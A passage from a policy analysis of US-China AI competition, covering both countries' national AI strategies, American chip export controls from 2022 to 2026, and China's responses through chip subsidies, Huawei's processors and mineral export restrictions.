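Ding treats this as a hypothesis and warns of "mirror-imaging", or assuming that another government reacts to events as one's own would. Chinese officials were also looking at several countries. DigiChina's *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy* translates a text that lists national AI strategies from the United States, Japan, Germany, the United Kingdom, France and Russia.

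A state can also borrow from another state's plan without fearing it. A health ministry that copies a foreign vaccination programme is reacting to another state, but this does not create a security dilemma. China's response to the Third Offset strategy is better evidence of a security dilemma because China answered military investment with military investment. Ding concluded that economic benefit was the "primary, immediate driving force" behind the civilian plan.

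Companies in the two countries were also investing in each other at the time. According to China Brief, investors based in China put $19 billion into American technology companies in 641 deals between 2012 and mid-2017. Google opened an AI laboratory in China in December 2017. Kania warned that the Chinese state could exploit these ties, but she also thought openness gave the United States an advantage.

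### From American leadership to "Winning the Race"

American documents became more confrontational in December 2017, when the Trump administration's National Security Strategy described China as a "strategic competitor" that took American innovation unfairly. The administration also promised to prioritise emerging technologies to "maintain our competitive advantage". The strategy dealt with rivalry with China in general, and AI was one of several technologies it covered.

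On 11 February 2019, the day Zwetsloot and Dafoe's article appeared on Lawfare, President Trump signed Executive Order 13859, "Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2019), from NITRD, the office that coordinates federal computing research, describes the resulting American AI Initiative as an effort to "promote and protect" the country's AI technology. Trump told agencies to give AI priority in their research budgets and to open more government data and computing power to researchers, but the order provided no new money. It also called for protecting critical AI technologies from "strategic competitors and adversarial nations", without naming China, the obvious example.

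The Biden administration gave AI a larger place in security policy, after the National Security Commission on AI, a body created by Congress, had pressed for that. In October 2024 President Biden signed a National Security Memorandum on AI with three aims:

- to lead the world in developing safe, secure and trustworthy AI;
- to use the most capable systems for national security;
- to build international rules for AI.

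Biden warned in the memorandum that a government that moved too slowly risked "losing ground to strategic competitors". The memorandum directed intelligence services to treat foreign operations against the American AI industry as a top priority, and it made the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute the main contact for companies that volunteered their models for testing. Biden therefore used the memorandum to pursue both a lead over rivals and more careful development.

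Trump returned to office in January 2025 and within days ordered a new plan to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The White House published it in July, after receiving submissions from AI companies and others. "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan", signed by three senior officials, said the United States was "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence" and compared this contest to the space race.

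The action plan has three parts, covering faster innovation, infrastructure such as data centres and power supply, and diplomacy and security. It recommends more than 90 steps to federal agencies, including quicker building permits, fewer regulations, the sale of complete American AI systems to allies, and tighter enforcement of export controls. Agencies had to carry out these steps with the powers and money they already had or could get from Congress. The plan names China, for instance in a section on countering its influence in international bodies.

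In November 2025 Trump also launched the Genesis Mission, ordering the Department of Energy to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data so that AI could speed up research. The order repeated the claim that the country was in a race for global dominance and compared the effort to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The order mostly concerns scientific research, so the wartime comparison shows how far the race framing had spread into ordinary science policy.

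Many measures in the action plan would make sense without the rivalry with China. A government that favors light regulation and cheap energy would want faster permits anyway. The rivalry better explains the measures that deny something to China or win other countries away from it. It also gives the rest of the plan a single justification, which is useful to officials seeking support from Congress and the public.

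### AI Plus and the 15th Five-Year Plan

In August 2025, a month after the American plan, the State Council issued guidelines for "AI Plus", a campaign to put AI to use throughout the economy. Premier Li Qiang had announced the campaign in March 2024, so it did not begin as a reply to that plan. The State Council wanted AI agents and devices such as smart glasses and AI phones to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. It also wanted China to have an "intelligent economy" and an "intelligent society" by 2035. The guidelines cover science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation.

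China's AI Plus targets measure how widely people use AI, whereas the American plan emphasised having the largest and most advanced AI industry. AI Plus fits Ding's view that a general-purpose technology makes a country richer mainly by spreading through its economy. AI Plus could still be competitive, since a government may think wide adoption is the best way to overtake a rival. China was also presenting itself abroad as a supporter of shared global rules for AI, which gave it a reason to avoid the language of dominance.

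In October 2025, the Communist Party's Central Committee set the direction of the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030. It endorsed AI Plus, put technological self-reliance among the main goals, and called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in core technologies including chips, machine tools and basic software. That phrase comes close to the definition of securitisation. It applies to technologies for which China depended on foreign suppliers, a dependence that American export controls had made more dangerous. Chinese policy on supply therefore looks most like a reaction, while its policy on using AI continues earlier economic plans.

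### Strategies outside the rivalry

Nearly 20 governments had national AI plans by February 2019, according to Zwetsloot and Dafoe. Stanford University's AI Index counted 75 by the end of 2023. Totals depend on what counts as a strategy, and CNAS counted only "more than a dozen" in April 2019, two months after Zwetsloot and Dafoe's higher figure. These differences are too small to explain the growth.

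Most of the 75 states had no prospect of winning a race against the United States or China. Canada published what is usually called the first national AI strategy in 2017 and gave it C$125 million, mostly to train, attract and keep researchers. Canadian universities had done pioneering work on deep learning, and American companies were hiring the researchers. India's government published a development strategy in 2018 under the slogan "AI for All", with health care, farming, education, cities and transport as its priorities. Neither government was preparing for a military threat from a rival's AI.

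*The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026), a policy analysis written in cooperation with Austria's defence ministry, argues that there are two contests. In one, the United States and China compete for global supremacy, and Späth thinks being first is decisive. In the other, the remaining states can get AI that is good enough for their purposes without building frontier models, because developers of openly available models have repeatedly caught up with the best ones within months. He advises these states to choose and diversify the suppliers they depend on, and he criticises most of them for trying to compete at the frontier anyway.

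This criticism suggests that race framing has influenced governments that are not in the race. But Späth's point about openly available models also weakens his claim about the two leaders. If others can catch up within months, a lead at the frontier may not be decisive for Washington or Beijing either, unless a few months are enough to gain a lasting military or industrial advantage.

Many governments without a great-power rival wrote AI strategies, so the United States and China would very probably have written theirs even if they had not been rivals. The existence of the two countries' strategies is therefore weak evidence of a race. Passages about dominance or denying technology to adversaries are stronger evidence, because Canada and India had no similar reason to write them.

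### A study of the words in the documents

Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, used a computer to compare official texts from the United States, the European Union and China, dated 2023 to 2025, to see whether the three governments mean the same thing by words such as "safety". They name three of the texts (the EU's AI Act, Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and China's Global AI Governance Initiative) but do not list the rest or give the total.

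Guo and Zhang first joined set phrases such as "high risk" into single terms. They then moved a window of 15 words through each text and recorded which terms appeared in it together. For every pair of terms they calculated a score called normalised pointwise mutual information:

NPMI(*x*, *y*) = log₂[P(*x*, *y*) / (P(*x*)P(*y*))] ÷ −log₂P(*x*, *y*)

Here P(*x*) is the share of windows that contain *x*, and P(*x*, *y*) is the share that contain both terms. The score is 0 if the two terms appear together as often as chance would predict, and 1 if neither appears without the other. Guo and Zhang built a network for each government by linking terms with positive scores, except for a few common terms that they linked by simple counts. A term's "degree centrality" is the share of the network's other terms that it is linked to.

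| | Most connected term | Terms most closely tied to "safety" |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | "high risk" (37% of other terms) | health (0.52), security (0.32) |
| United States | "risk" (39%) | robustness (0.38), reliability (0.34) |
| China | *anquan* (29%) | stability (0.24), evaluation or testing (0.23) |

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. Guo and Zhang conclude that the EU treats AI as a product that needs a certificate, the United States as a system that should work reliably, and China as infrastructure that must not disturb social order. They think governments fail to agree partly because officials use the same words for different things. They say this undermines the realist explanation that states fail to cooperate because they are competing over a single asset.

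The American result is fragile because its strongest link, between "safety" and "robustness", seems to come from one passage. A word that occurs once falls into 15 successive windows, and "robustness" occurs in 15 windows of the American texts, 14 of which also contain "safety". The counts for "reliability" suggest the same. The Chinese link between *anquan* and "stability" is better supported, since "stability" occurs in 135 windows and 128 of them also contain *anquan*. The American texts may also be out of date, because Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office.

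The study is more useful for understanding regulation than for testing whether there is a race. Guo and Zhang looked at which words surround "safety", and their results include no term for race or competition. A government can regulate chatbots to preserve social order while its armed forces buy AI because they fear another country's AI. Different meanings of "safety" in chatbot rules would not show why armed forces buy AI.

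Text analysis of this kind cannot establish motives. A government may write about development while preparing for conflict, or write about a race to win funding. Guo and Zhang acknowledge that policy texts record how governance is supposed to work, which may differ from practice. Early drafts, minutes of meetings and changes in budgets would be better evidence of what officials feared.

### A chain of reaction or parallel policies

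The strategies are mostly parallel industrial policies, though some parts are reactions to other governments. China's civilian plans, from the 2015 internet campaign through the 2017 targets to AI Plus, aim mainly at economic growth. The American reports of 2016 likewise dealt with research and jobs. Each country would probably have published most of this even if the other had not existed.

The documented reactions differ in kind. Chinese planners borrowed from American civilian policy, answered American military plans with military investment, and later treated securing chips and software as urgent. American officials referred to an unnamed "strategic competitor" in 2019 and spoke openly of a race in 2025, and they added measures meant to hold China back. Washington spoke of a race between two nations far more than Beijing did, at a time when Washington considered itself ahead. This fits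 a wish for primacy at least as well as a fear of falling behind, although a leader that sees its advantage shrinking may also be afraid.

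## US chip export controls from October 2022 to November 2026

The export controls on AI chips are the strongest American measures to hold China back. An export control is a government rule that forbids sending certain goods or technology abroad, or requires a licence to do so. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules. On 7 October 2022 it barred companies from selling the most powerful AI chips to China without a licence, and told them to expect applications to be refused. It also restricted exports of the machines China would need to make such chips itself.

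Chips are easier to control than the other things that go into AI. Anyone can copy a program or read a published method, but compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models, comes from physical chips that customs officers can stop at a border. Only a few companies can make the best chips.

### How BIS scores a chip

BIS multiplies the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, by the length of those operations in bits. Since 2023 it has called the result total processing performance (TPP). A chip can usually do about twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones each second, so multiplying by the length gives about the same score for both, and a seller cannot lower the score by quoting a different kind of operation.

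The A100, a chip from the American company Nvidia, does about 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second. This gives it a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992, just above the threshold of 4,800 that BIS set in 2022.

The 2022 control also applied only to chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Developers train large models on thousands of chips that must keep sharing their results, so a slow link wastes part of the chips' computing power. The A100 had a link speed of exactly 600. Within weeks, Nvidia offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same score of 4,992 but a link speed of 400, so it needed no licence.

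BIS closed this gap in October 2023 by dropping the condition about links. It also began to use performance density, which is a chip's score divided by its area in square millimetres. Without this measure, a buyer could have combined many small chips that each scored under 4,800. A chip with a density of 5.92 or more now falls under the strictest control if it scores at least 1,600. A less dense chip can still need a licence if it scores at least 2,400.

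Nvidia then designed the H20 for China. It does 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of 2,368, just below the 2,400 threshold. Its area is about 814 square millimetres, giving a density of 2.9. The rules would have covered it at a density of 3.2, because the score threshold for chips that dense is 1,600.

| Nvidia chip | Trillion 16-bit operations a second | TPP | Link (gigabytes a second) | Covered by the 2022 criteria? | Covered by the 2023 criteria? |
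|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 900 | No | No |
| H200 | about 989 | about 15,800 | 900 | Yes | Yes |

TPP measures a chip's arithmetic performance but not its memory. The H20 could read data from its memory faster than the H100, Nvidia's best chip of 2022, and memory speed often limits how quickly a chip can run a trained model. A chip with a low TPP could therefore still be very useful for running a chatbot with millions of users.

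### How American rules reach foreign factories

Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, but the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them. US export law applies to TSMC through the foreign direct product rule, which covers products made abroad using certain American technology or software, or in a plant whose essential equipment was made using such technology.

If a Chinese company designs its own AI chip and asks TSMC to make it, TSMC needs an American licence to deliver the chip, even if it never enters the United States. US law applies because TSMC uses machines from American suppliers such as Applied Materials and KLA, and the Chinese designers probably used American design software. TSMC could refuse to comply, but it would risk losing the machines, spare parts and engineers it depends on. The first Trump administration used this method against the Chinese telecoms company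 Huawei in 2020, and the Biden administration applied it to a whole class of chips in 2022.

The controls work because few companies can do certain steps in chipmaking, which leaves Chinese buyers with little choice of supplier. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on chips. Three American companies and Japan's Tokyo Electron supply much of the other advanced equipment. Three companies make nearly all high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI processor. The United States needed help from its allies because ASML and Tokyo Electron could have sold substitutes for some American machines. The Netherlands and Japan introduced their own restrictions in 2023.

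The 2022 rules on chipmaking covered factories in China that make advanced memory or processors of the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or finer. American citizens needed a licence to help these factories. The Bureau of Industry and Security revised the list of controlled machines in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) and extended the controls in December 2024.

The December 2024 changes also aimed to control each narrow point in the supply chain. According to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created eight new categories of controlled goods and revised eight others, covering high-bandwidth memory, chipmaking equipment and related software. The title of BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024)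 indicates that it also extended its authority over more foreign-made goods. On the same day, BIS added 140 organisations to the Entity List, which names foreign companies and institutions that cannot receive American goods without a licence.

### What officials said they wanted

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, explained the aim in a speech in September 2022, three weeks before the first rule. The United States had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in sensitive technologies, but Sullivan said this was no longer enough and that the country had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips.

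The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified the rule in its text by arguing that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to develop weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, to speed up military decisions and to improve autonomous systems. It also mentioned surveillance and other human rights abuses. BIS kept to this reasoning when it revised the rules, and described the 2023 controls as covering chips "critical for military advantage".

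The first rule came 54 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so it was not a response to public excitement about chatbots or to a Chinese chatbot that had caught up. Its drafters were thinking about supercomputers as much as language models. In April 2021 the Commerce Department had already blacklisted seven Chinese supercomputing organisations that it linked to the country's military.

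Sullivan's later statements mixed rivalry with other worries. In 2023 he described the controls as a "small yard" with a "high fence", meaning strict limits on a few technologies and open trade in the rest. In an Axios interview in January 2025, as he was leaving office, he wanted the United States to stay ahead of China in AI, and he warned that mishandling the technology could spread lethal weapons, destroy jobs and flood the public with false information. Most of those dangers would exist without China, and they are reasons for caution as well as speed.

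The official reasons include both fear and a wish for primacy. A government that feared only Chinese weapons would try to keep chips from weapons designers. BIS could argue that a broad ban is still defensive because it had no reliable way to block only those designers, since a Chinese company can buy chips for a shopping site and let the army use them.

Defence does not require the largest possible lead. A state seeking only security would want roughly the policy of staying safely ahead, which Sullivan rejected when American chip companies were already far in front. The 2024 measures also suggest aims beyond defence. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* says they aim to delay China's development of advanced AI and impair its effort to build its own chip industry. *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules*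 (2024) links the rules to chips for advanced weapons. A chip industry supplies cars and telephones as well as missiles, so an attempt to hold back the whole industry goes well beyond countering the military threat.

The best reading of the Biden policy is that officials justified it by security fears and came to seek primacy. They may sincerely have believed that only a large lead would keep the United States safe. But Chinese officials could see only what the controls did, not the beliefs behind them, and a policy that slows a rival's whole chip industry looks hostile whatever the motive. Jervis's point that defence is hard to tell from offence therefore applies to export controls as well as to weapons.

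### The diffusion rule

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration extended the controls to most of the world. Its AI Diffusion Rule divided countries into three groups. The United States and 18 close partners could buy chips with few limits, while countries under an American arms embargo, including China, remained almost shut out. Every other country faced a cap on how many chips it could buy.

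The cap for most of these countries was a total of 790 million TPP through 2027. An H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, so each country could receive about 50,000 of them. Companies could exceed the cap if they met security conditions. The capped countries included India, Poland and Switzerland, which few American officials regarded as military threats.

One purpose of the cap was to stop China from obtaining chips through third countries. It also ensured that most of the world's largest AI data centres would be in the United States or in countries it trusted. The concern with smuggling fits fear of China, but limiting chip exports to Switzerland is easier to explain as a wish to keep the US lead in AI.

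The Bureau of Industry and Security tightened checks on chip factories at the same time. In late 2024, investigators had found TSMC-made parts in a Huawei AI processor, apparently ordered by another Chinese company. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) addressed such orders by requiring factories to presume that an advanced processor was a controlled AI chip, unless an approved company had designed it or other evidence, such as a low transistor count, showed otherwise.

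Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the diffusion rule. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, saying it would burden American companies and offend dozens of friendly countries. Trump's officials wanted those countries to build their AI on American chips. They kept the ban on sending the most advanced chips to China, so they still aimed to lead the world in AI, even though they had dropped Biden's method.

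### The H20 and the H200

The Trump administration at first treated China more strictly than Biden had. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that the H20, although it scored below the thresholds, would need a licence because of the speed of its memory and links. Nvidia expected to lose $5.5 billion on stock and orders it could no longer use.

In July the administration changed its mind, and Nvidia said that officials had promised to grant licences. The next month Nvidia and its American competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from selling such chips in China. Lawyers questioned whether the arrangement was legal, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

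Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the sales, saying that the United States should sell China enough for its developers to become "addicted to the American technology stack" while keeping the best chips for itself. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States had used the H20 ban in trade negotiations. In September 2025, BIS extended the Entity List to any company at least half owned by listed organisations, but in November it suspended the change for a year as part of a trade truce with China.

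In December 2025, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China. The H200's performance score is more than three times the original threshold and nearly seven times that of the H20, which his administration had banned eight months earlier. The government would receive 25% of the chips' value, this time through a tariff charged when they entered the United States on their way from Taiwan to China.

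In January 2026, BIS replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports to China of chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below a set limit. An exporter also had to show that it would sell no more than half as many chips to China as to American customers, and have the chips tested in the United States. These terms allowed very large sales.

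In November 2026, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used his powers under the export control law to publish the licence figures. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports requests to sell 3.4 million chips, about a quarter of which BIS had approved. The Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026) reports that by 11 May 2026 BIS had approved 21 applications for 879,868 chips, all of them Nvidia's H200 or AMD's comparable MI325X.

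The buyers included Tencent (150,000 chips), Alibaba (75,000), Baidu (43,000) and the carmaker BYD (4,000), all of which the Defense Department lists as having ties to the Chinese military. Their 272,000 chips are 31% of the total. A government that blocked chips mainly out of fear of the Chinese army would be unlikely to license so many to companies on that list, although BIS maintained that its conditions protected national security.

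Few of these chips had reached China. By May roughly 10 companies had permission to buy H200s but none had received any, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce in charge of BIS, told Congress there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). In November Nvidia confirmed only "limited shipments" and said it had stopped them, though it still had approvals. The 879,868 figure therefore reflects what Washington was willing to sell, and is a poor measure of how much computing power China gained. Beijing's policy on buying American chips also affected the trade.

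Chinese companies gave feedback on the conditions through Nvidia. Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026) describes testimony to members of Congress by Tim Teter, Nvidia's senior lawyer. The Commerce Department had shown Nvidia its draft conditions in early 2026. Nvidia asked Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps others for comments, and Teter passed on their position in a call with American agencies. The committee that questioned him published a summary of the testimony, and Commerce replied that officials routinely discuss conditions with licence applicants. The episode looks more like regulated trade than a blockade, though it is unknown whether the department accepted any of the changes.

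### Renting chips in third countries

A Chinese company could also use American chips without importing them, for example by renting computing power from a data centre in Malaysia, sending its data over the internet and receiving a trained model. BIS had earlier advised that providing computing power was not an export, because the provider shipped nothing to the user, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains.

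Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* links the growth of this business to the decision to shelve the diffusion rule, which would have limited chip exports to countries such as Malaysia. It cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that chips rented abroad supplied 24% of China's AI computing power.

On 16 November 2026, BIS released a rule restricting remote access to GPUs. It took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule refers to "Super Intelligence (SI)" chips, the name the Trump administration has used since September 2026 for what is usually called AI. The name does not indicate how advanced the technology is. According to the rule's text, as quoted in Johnson (2026), *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips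 abroad*, BIS wanted to make it harder for companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips.

A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that will provide more than 12 million TPP to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. That threshold is equivalent to about 760 H200 chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate of about 750.

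The limit applies to the combined computing power of data centres that share work. If a Malaysian company rents 500 H200s to a Chinese customer at each of two linked sites, each site provides about 7.9 million TPP, which is below the limit. Together they provide 15.8 million, so the company needs a licence.

The rule also covers chips already in place. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a foreign data centre needs permission if it later starts using its chips for restricted customers. Operators that already served such customers had 90 days to get a licence. A supplier must ask who the data centre's customers are and who owns them. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS presumes the supplier knows of a prohibited use if the data centre won't answer.

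BIS also required licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because it saw a high risk that buyers there would pass them on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they report their shipments. About 40 countries already faced similar licence requirements, as Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes. The same rule formally repealed Biden's diffusion rule but brought back one of its main ideas, control over chips in third countries.

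The new rule has limits because BIS will consider licences case by case and has exempted systems that recommend goods or posts to users of shops and social media. Its legal basis is also open to challenge. BIS had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, which suggests that it once doubted it already had that power. Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that the House of Representatives had passed such a bill, but the Senate was still considering several proposals.

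### The dispute inside the administration

*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, unusually describes the agency's own rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, took this as a sign that the Commerce Department had resisted the rule to the end.

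The argument had centred on Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented computing power to Chinese customers. American investigators suspected it of diverting Nvidia chips to China, which Megaspeed denied. In the Associated Press' *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026), Bessent complains that the Treasury, State and Defense departments had wanted to blacklist the company for months, but that "Commerce has the pen".

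In *Scoop*, an Axios report based on six unnamed sources, Caputo and Curi (2026) say that Trump approved action against suspected diversion in May, in August and on 5 November 2026, and that Lutnick delayed it each time. Lutnick reportedly warned that the controls would "start a trade war with China", and his colleagues answered that China was already doing what he feared. In a second Axios article, also titled *Scoop*, Curi and Caputo (2026) add that Commerce had put no company on the Entity List for more than a year. The department denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick. The sources may have had their own reasons to blame Lutnick, but the Entity List record comes from published documents.

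The rule appeared days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over his ties to a former Megaspeed executive. He later returned to the company. The scandal probably explains much of the rule's timing, but the idea was older. The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China’s Remote Access* had already described work on such a rule, and Biden's diffusion rule had addressed the same problem.

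Trump did not fully commit to the rule even after it came out. Within hours, as he left for a trip that included talks with Xi Jinping, he told reporters that there were "two different views" and that neither was wrong. One of them was that the United States should not insult China (Waldvogel, Cook and Lerman, 2026, *Nvidia turmoil exposes growing rift inside Trump's White House*). On 20 November Bessent, who had pushed hardest for the new rule, said that the existing restrictions were sufficient.

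### What the continuity and the reversals imply

Both the Biden and Trump administrations barred China from the best American chips. Trump revoked Biden's main AI order but left the chip thresholds in place, and his administration later tightened control over data centres abroad. The rivalry would explain this continuity if it pushes any president towards restrictions. But the continuity could also arise if officials in both parties believed in American primacy, or if Congress punished presidents who seemed weak on China, so it cannot show on its own that the pressure is structural.

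Much of the tightening also has a simpler cause, which is that officials were closing gaps in their own policy. BIS changed the rules in 2023 after Nvidia sold the A800, restricted the H20 after Nvidia designed it to fit the new limits, and turned to data centres after Chinese companies rented chips abroad. Once a government has decided to deny a product to a rival, each successful workaround gives it a reason to add another rule, even if the rival has built no new weapon. The original decision in 2022 therefore needs more explanation than the later ones.

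The reversals are harder to explain as the result of a security dilemma. Nothing suggests that China became less threatening between April 2025, when the US banned H20 sales, and July, when it allowed them, or by December, when Trump cleared a much stronger chip. American leaders were under pressure but could still choose to sell, ban or bargain. If they had felt that they had no choice but to deny China computing power, they would hardly have accepted a share of the revenue from selling it.

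Lutnick and Bessent disagreed mostly about means, though. Lutnick wanted China to depend on American chips, while Bessent wanted to keep China from using the best ones, and both said their approach would keep the United States ahead. A different commerce secretary might well have acted against Megaspeed months earlier, but would probably have faced the same demand to preserve the US lead.

Structural pressure can also favour restraint. Lutnick and Trump worried about a rupture with China, which supplies minerals that American factories need. After the November rule, Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash* reported that Beijing had warned of countermeasures but extended its pause on restricting some of those minerals. Fear of losing these supplies would give any president a reason to relax chip controls.

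## How China responded, and whether it is racing

A security dilemma requires both sides to react. If the American chip controls set one off, Chinese policy should have changed after October 2022 in ways that China's earlier plans cannot explain. Since then the Chinese government has put more money into domestic chips, discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's products and restricted exports of minerals that American factories need. Some of these policies were new, but others began long before the controls.

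### Paying for a chip industry

In 2014, eight years before the first broad American rule on AI chips, the Chinese government set up the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, usually called the Big Fund. It buys stakes in companies that design chips, make them or supply chip factories. Investors put in about 139 billion yuan at the start, about 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion (about $47 billion) in May 2024. In 2015 the government set a goal that Chinese manufacturers would get 70% of their core components and basic materials from within China by 2025.

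Chips were one of China's largest imports at the time, which gave the government an economic reason to want its own industry. The third round of funding would probably have happened without the American controls, since the three rounds came about five years apart. American pressure may explain its size. The second round was 47% larger than the first, and the third was 69% larger than the second. Two increases are too few to prove much, though, and the second round also came after American action against Chinese companies. Washington briefly cut off the telecoms company ZTE in 2018 and restricted Huawei in 2019. State funding for chips is best seen as an old policy that American pressure probably enlarged.

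### Huawei's chips and the retreat from Nvidia

Huawei announced its Ascend AI processors in 2018, before the United States restricted the company. TSMC manufactured the early ones. After a 2020 US rule stopped TSMC from supplying it, Huawei turned to SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer. Huawei therefore began designing AI chips for its own reasons, but it makes them in China largely because of American policy.

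For years the Chinese state wanted domestic chips more than Chinese companies did. Internet companies preferred Nvidia's chips, which were faster and worked with CUDA, the Nvidia software that most AI engineers knew. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*, a Russian account of remarks by Huawei's rotating chairman Eric Xu, dates the change to the American ban on the H20 in April 2025. Officials in Beijing then began pressing companies to switch. Washington lifted the ban three months later, but the pressure continued. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, and some officials were reportedly offended by Lutnick's remark about getting Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology.

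Baptista and Pan report in *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* that by 2026 Chinese companies needed their own government's approval to import the Nvidia chips that Washington allowed. Beijing was restricting purchases while Washington was easing sales, which a simple model in which each side copies the other's last move would not predict. It makes sense if Chinese officials had concluded from the H20 ban that Washington could stop the supply again at any time. Xu gave the same reason, saying that Huawei's chips were less powerful than imported ones but that customers could count on getting them.

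Baptista and Pan report figures from the market research company IDC for the first half of 2026. Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips in China, 44% fewer than a year earlier. Huawei shipped 572,000, up from a little over 300,000. Nvidia had 34% of the market and Huawei had 28%. Four other Chinese suppliers, led by Alibaba's chip unit, had 19% between them. Xu claimed that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia, but he stood to benefit from the claim and acknowledged that Nvidia's share was hard to establish.

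IDC's growth rates imply that Nvidia shipped about 530,000 fewer chips than a year before, while shipments of the specialised chips that Huawei and other Chinese companies mostly make rose by about 450,000, nearly offsetting the drop in number. But a count of chips is a poor measure of compute. An H200 is far more powerful than an H20, and IDC did not specify which Nvidia models it counted or whether it included smuggled ones. Some analysts expect Chinese chips to gain much more of the market. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports a forecast that would leave foreign suppliers with a tenth.

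### Minerals as leverage

China dominates the supply of several minerals used in chips, satellites and weapons. It produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, about 80% of natural graphite and 36% of mined antimony, according to American government estimates for 2025 reported in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). In 2023 Beijing began requiring licences for some of these exports, and it later banned others from going to the United States, each time within days after a foreign measure.

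| Chinese measure | Announced | What had just happened | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences for gallium and germanium | July 2023 | The Netherlands published limits on chipmaking machines, at American urging | 3 |
| Licences for graphite | October 2023 | The US closed the gap that had allowed the A800 | 3 |
| Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the US | December 2024 | The US extended its controls on chipmaking and memory | 1 |
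| Licences for seven rare earths | April 2025 | Trump announced tariffs on most of the world | 2 |
| Much wider rare earth controls | October 2025 | The US extended the Entity List to subsidiaries | 10 |

The timing is the clearest evidence of reaction in Chinese policy. But officials can't draft such rules in a day, so they must have prepared them and waited for an occasion. The export control law they relied on dates from 2020. China had also used rare earths as leverage in 2010, when shipments to Japan stopped during a territorial dispute, long before anyone spoke of an AI race. The April 2025 measure was a response to tariffs and had little to do with AI.

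China's October 2025 rare earth rules were plainly a response to American chip policy, and they copied its methods. Beijing claimed authority over goods made abroad if Chinese rare earths accounted for as little as 0.1% of their value, much as Washington claims authority over chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan. The rules also required case-by-case review of applications to use the materials in advanced chips or in AI with military uses.

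Trump and Xi agreed a truce at the end of that month, and China suspended the October rules and its ban on mineral exports to the United States for a year. In VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American policy institute, points out that even under the suspension, exporters need licences and may not sell to the American military.

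### The warning of November 2026

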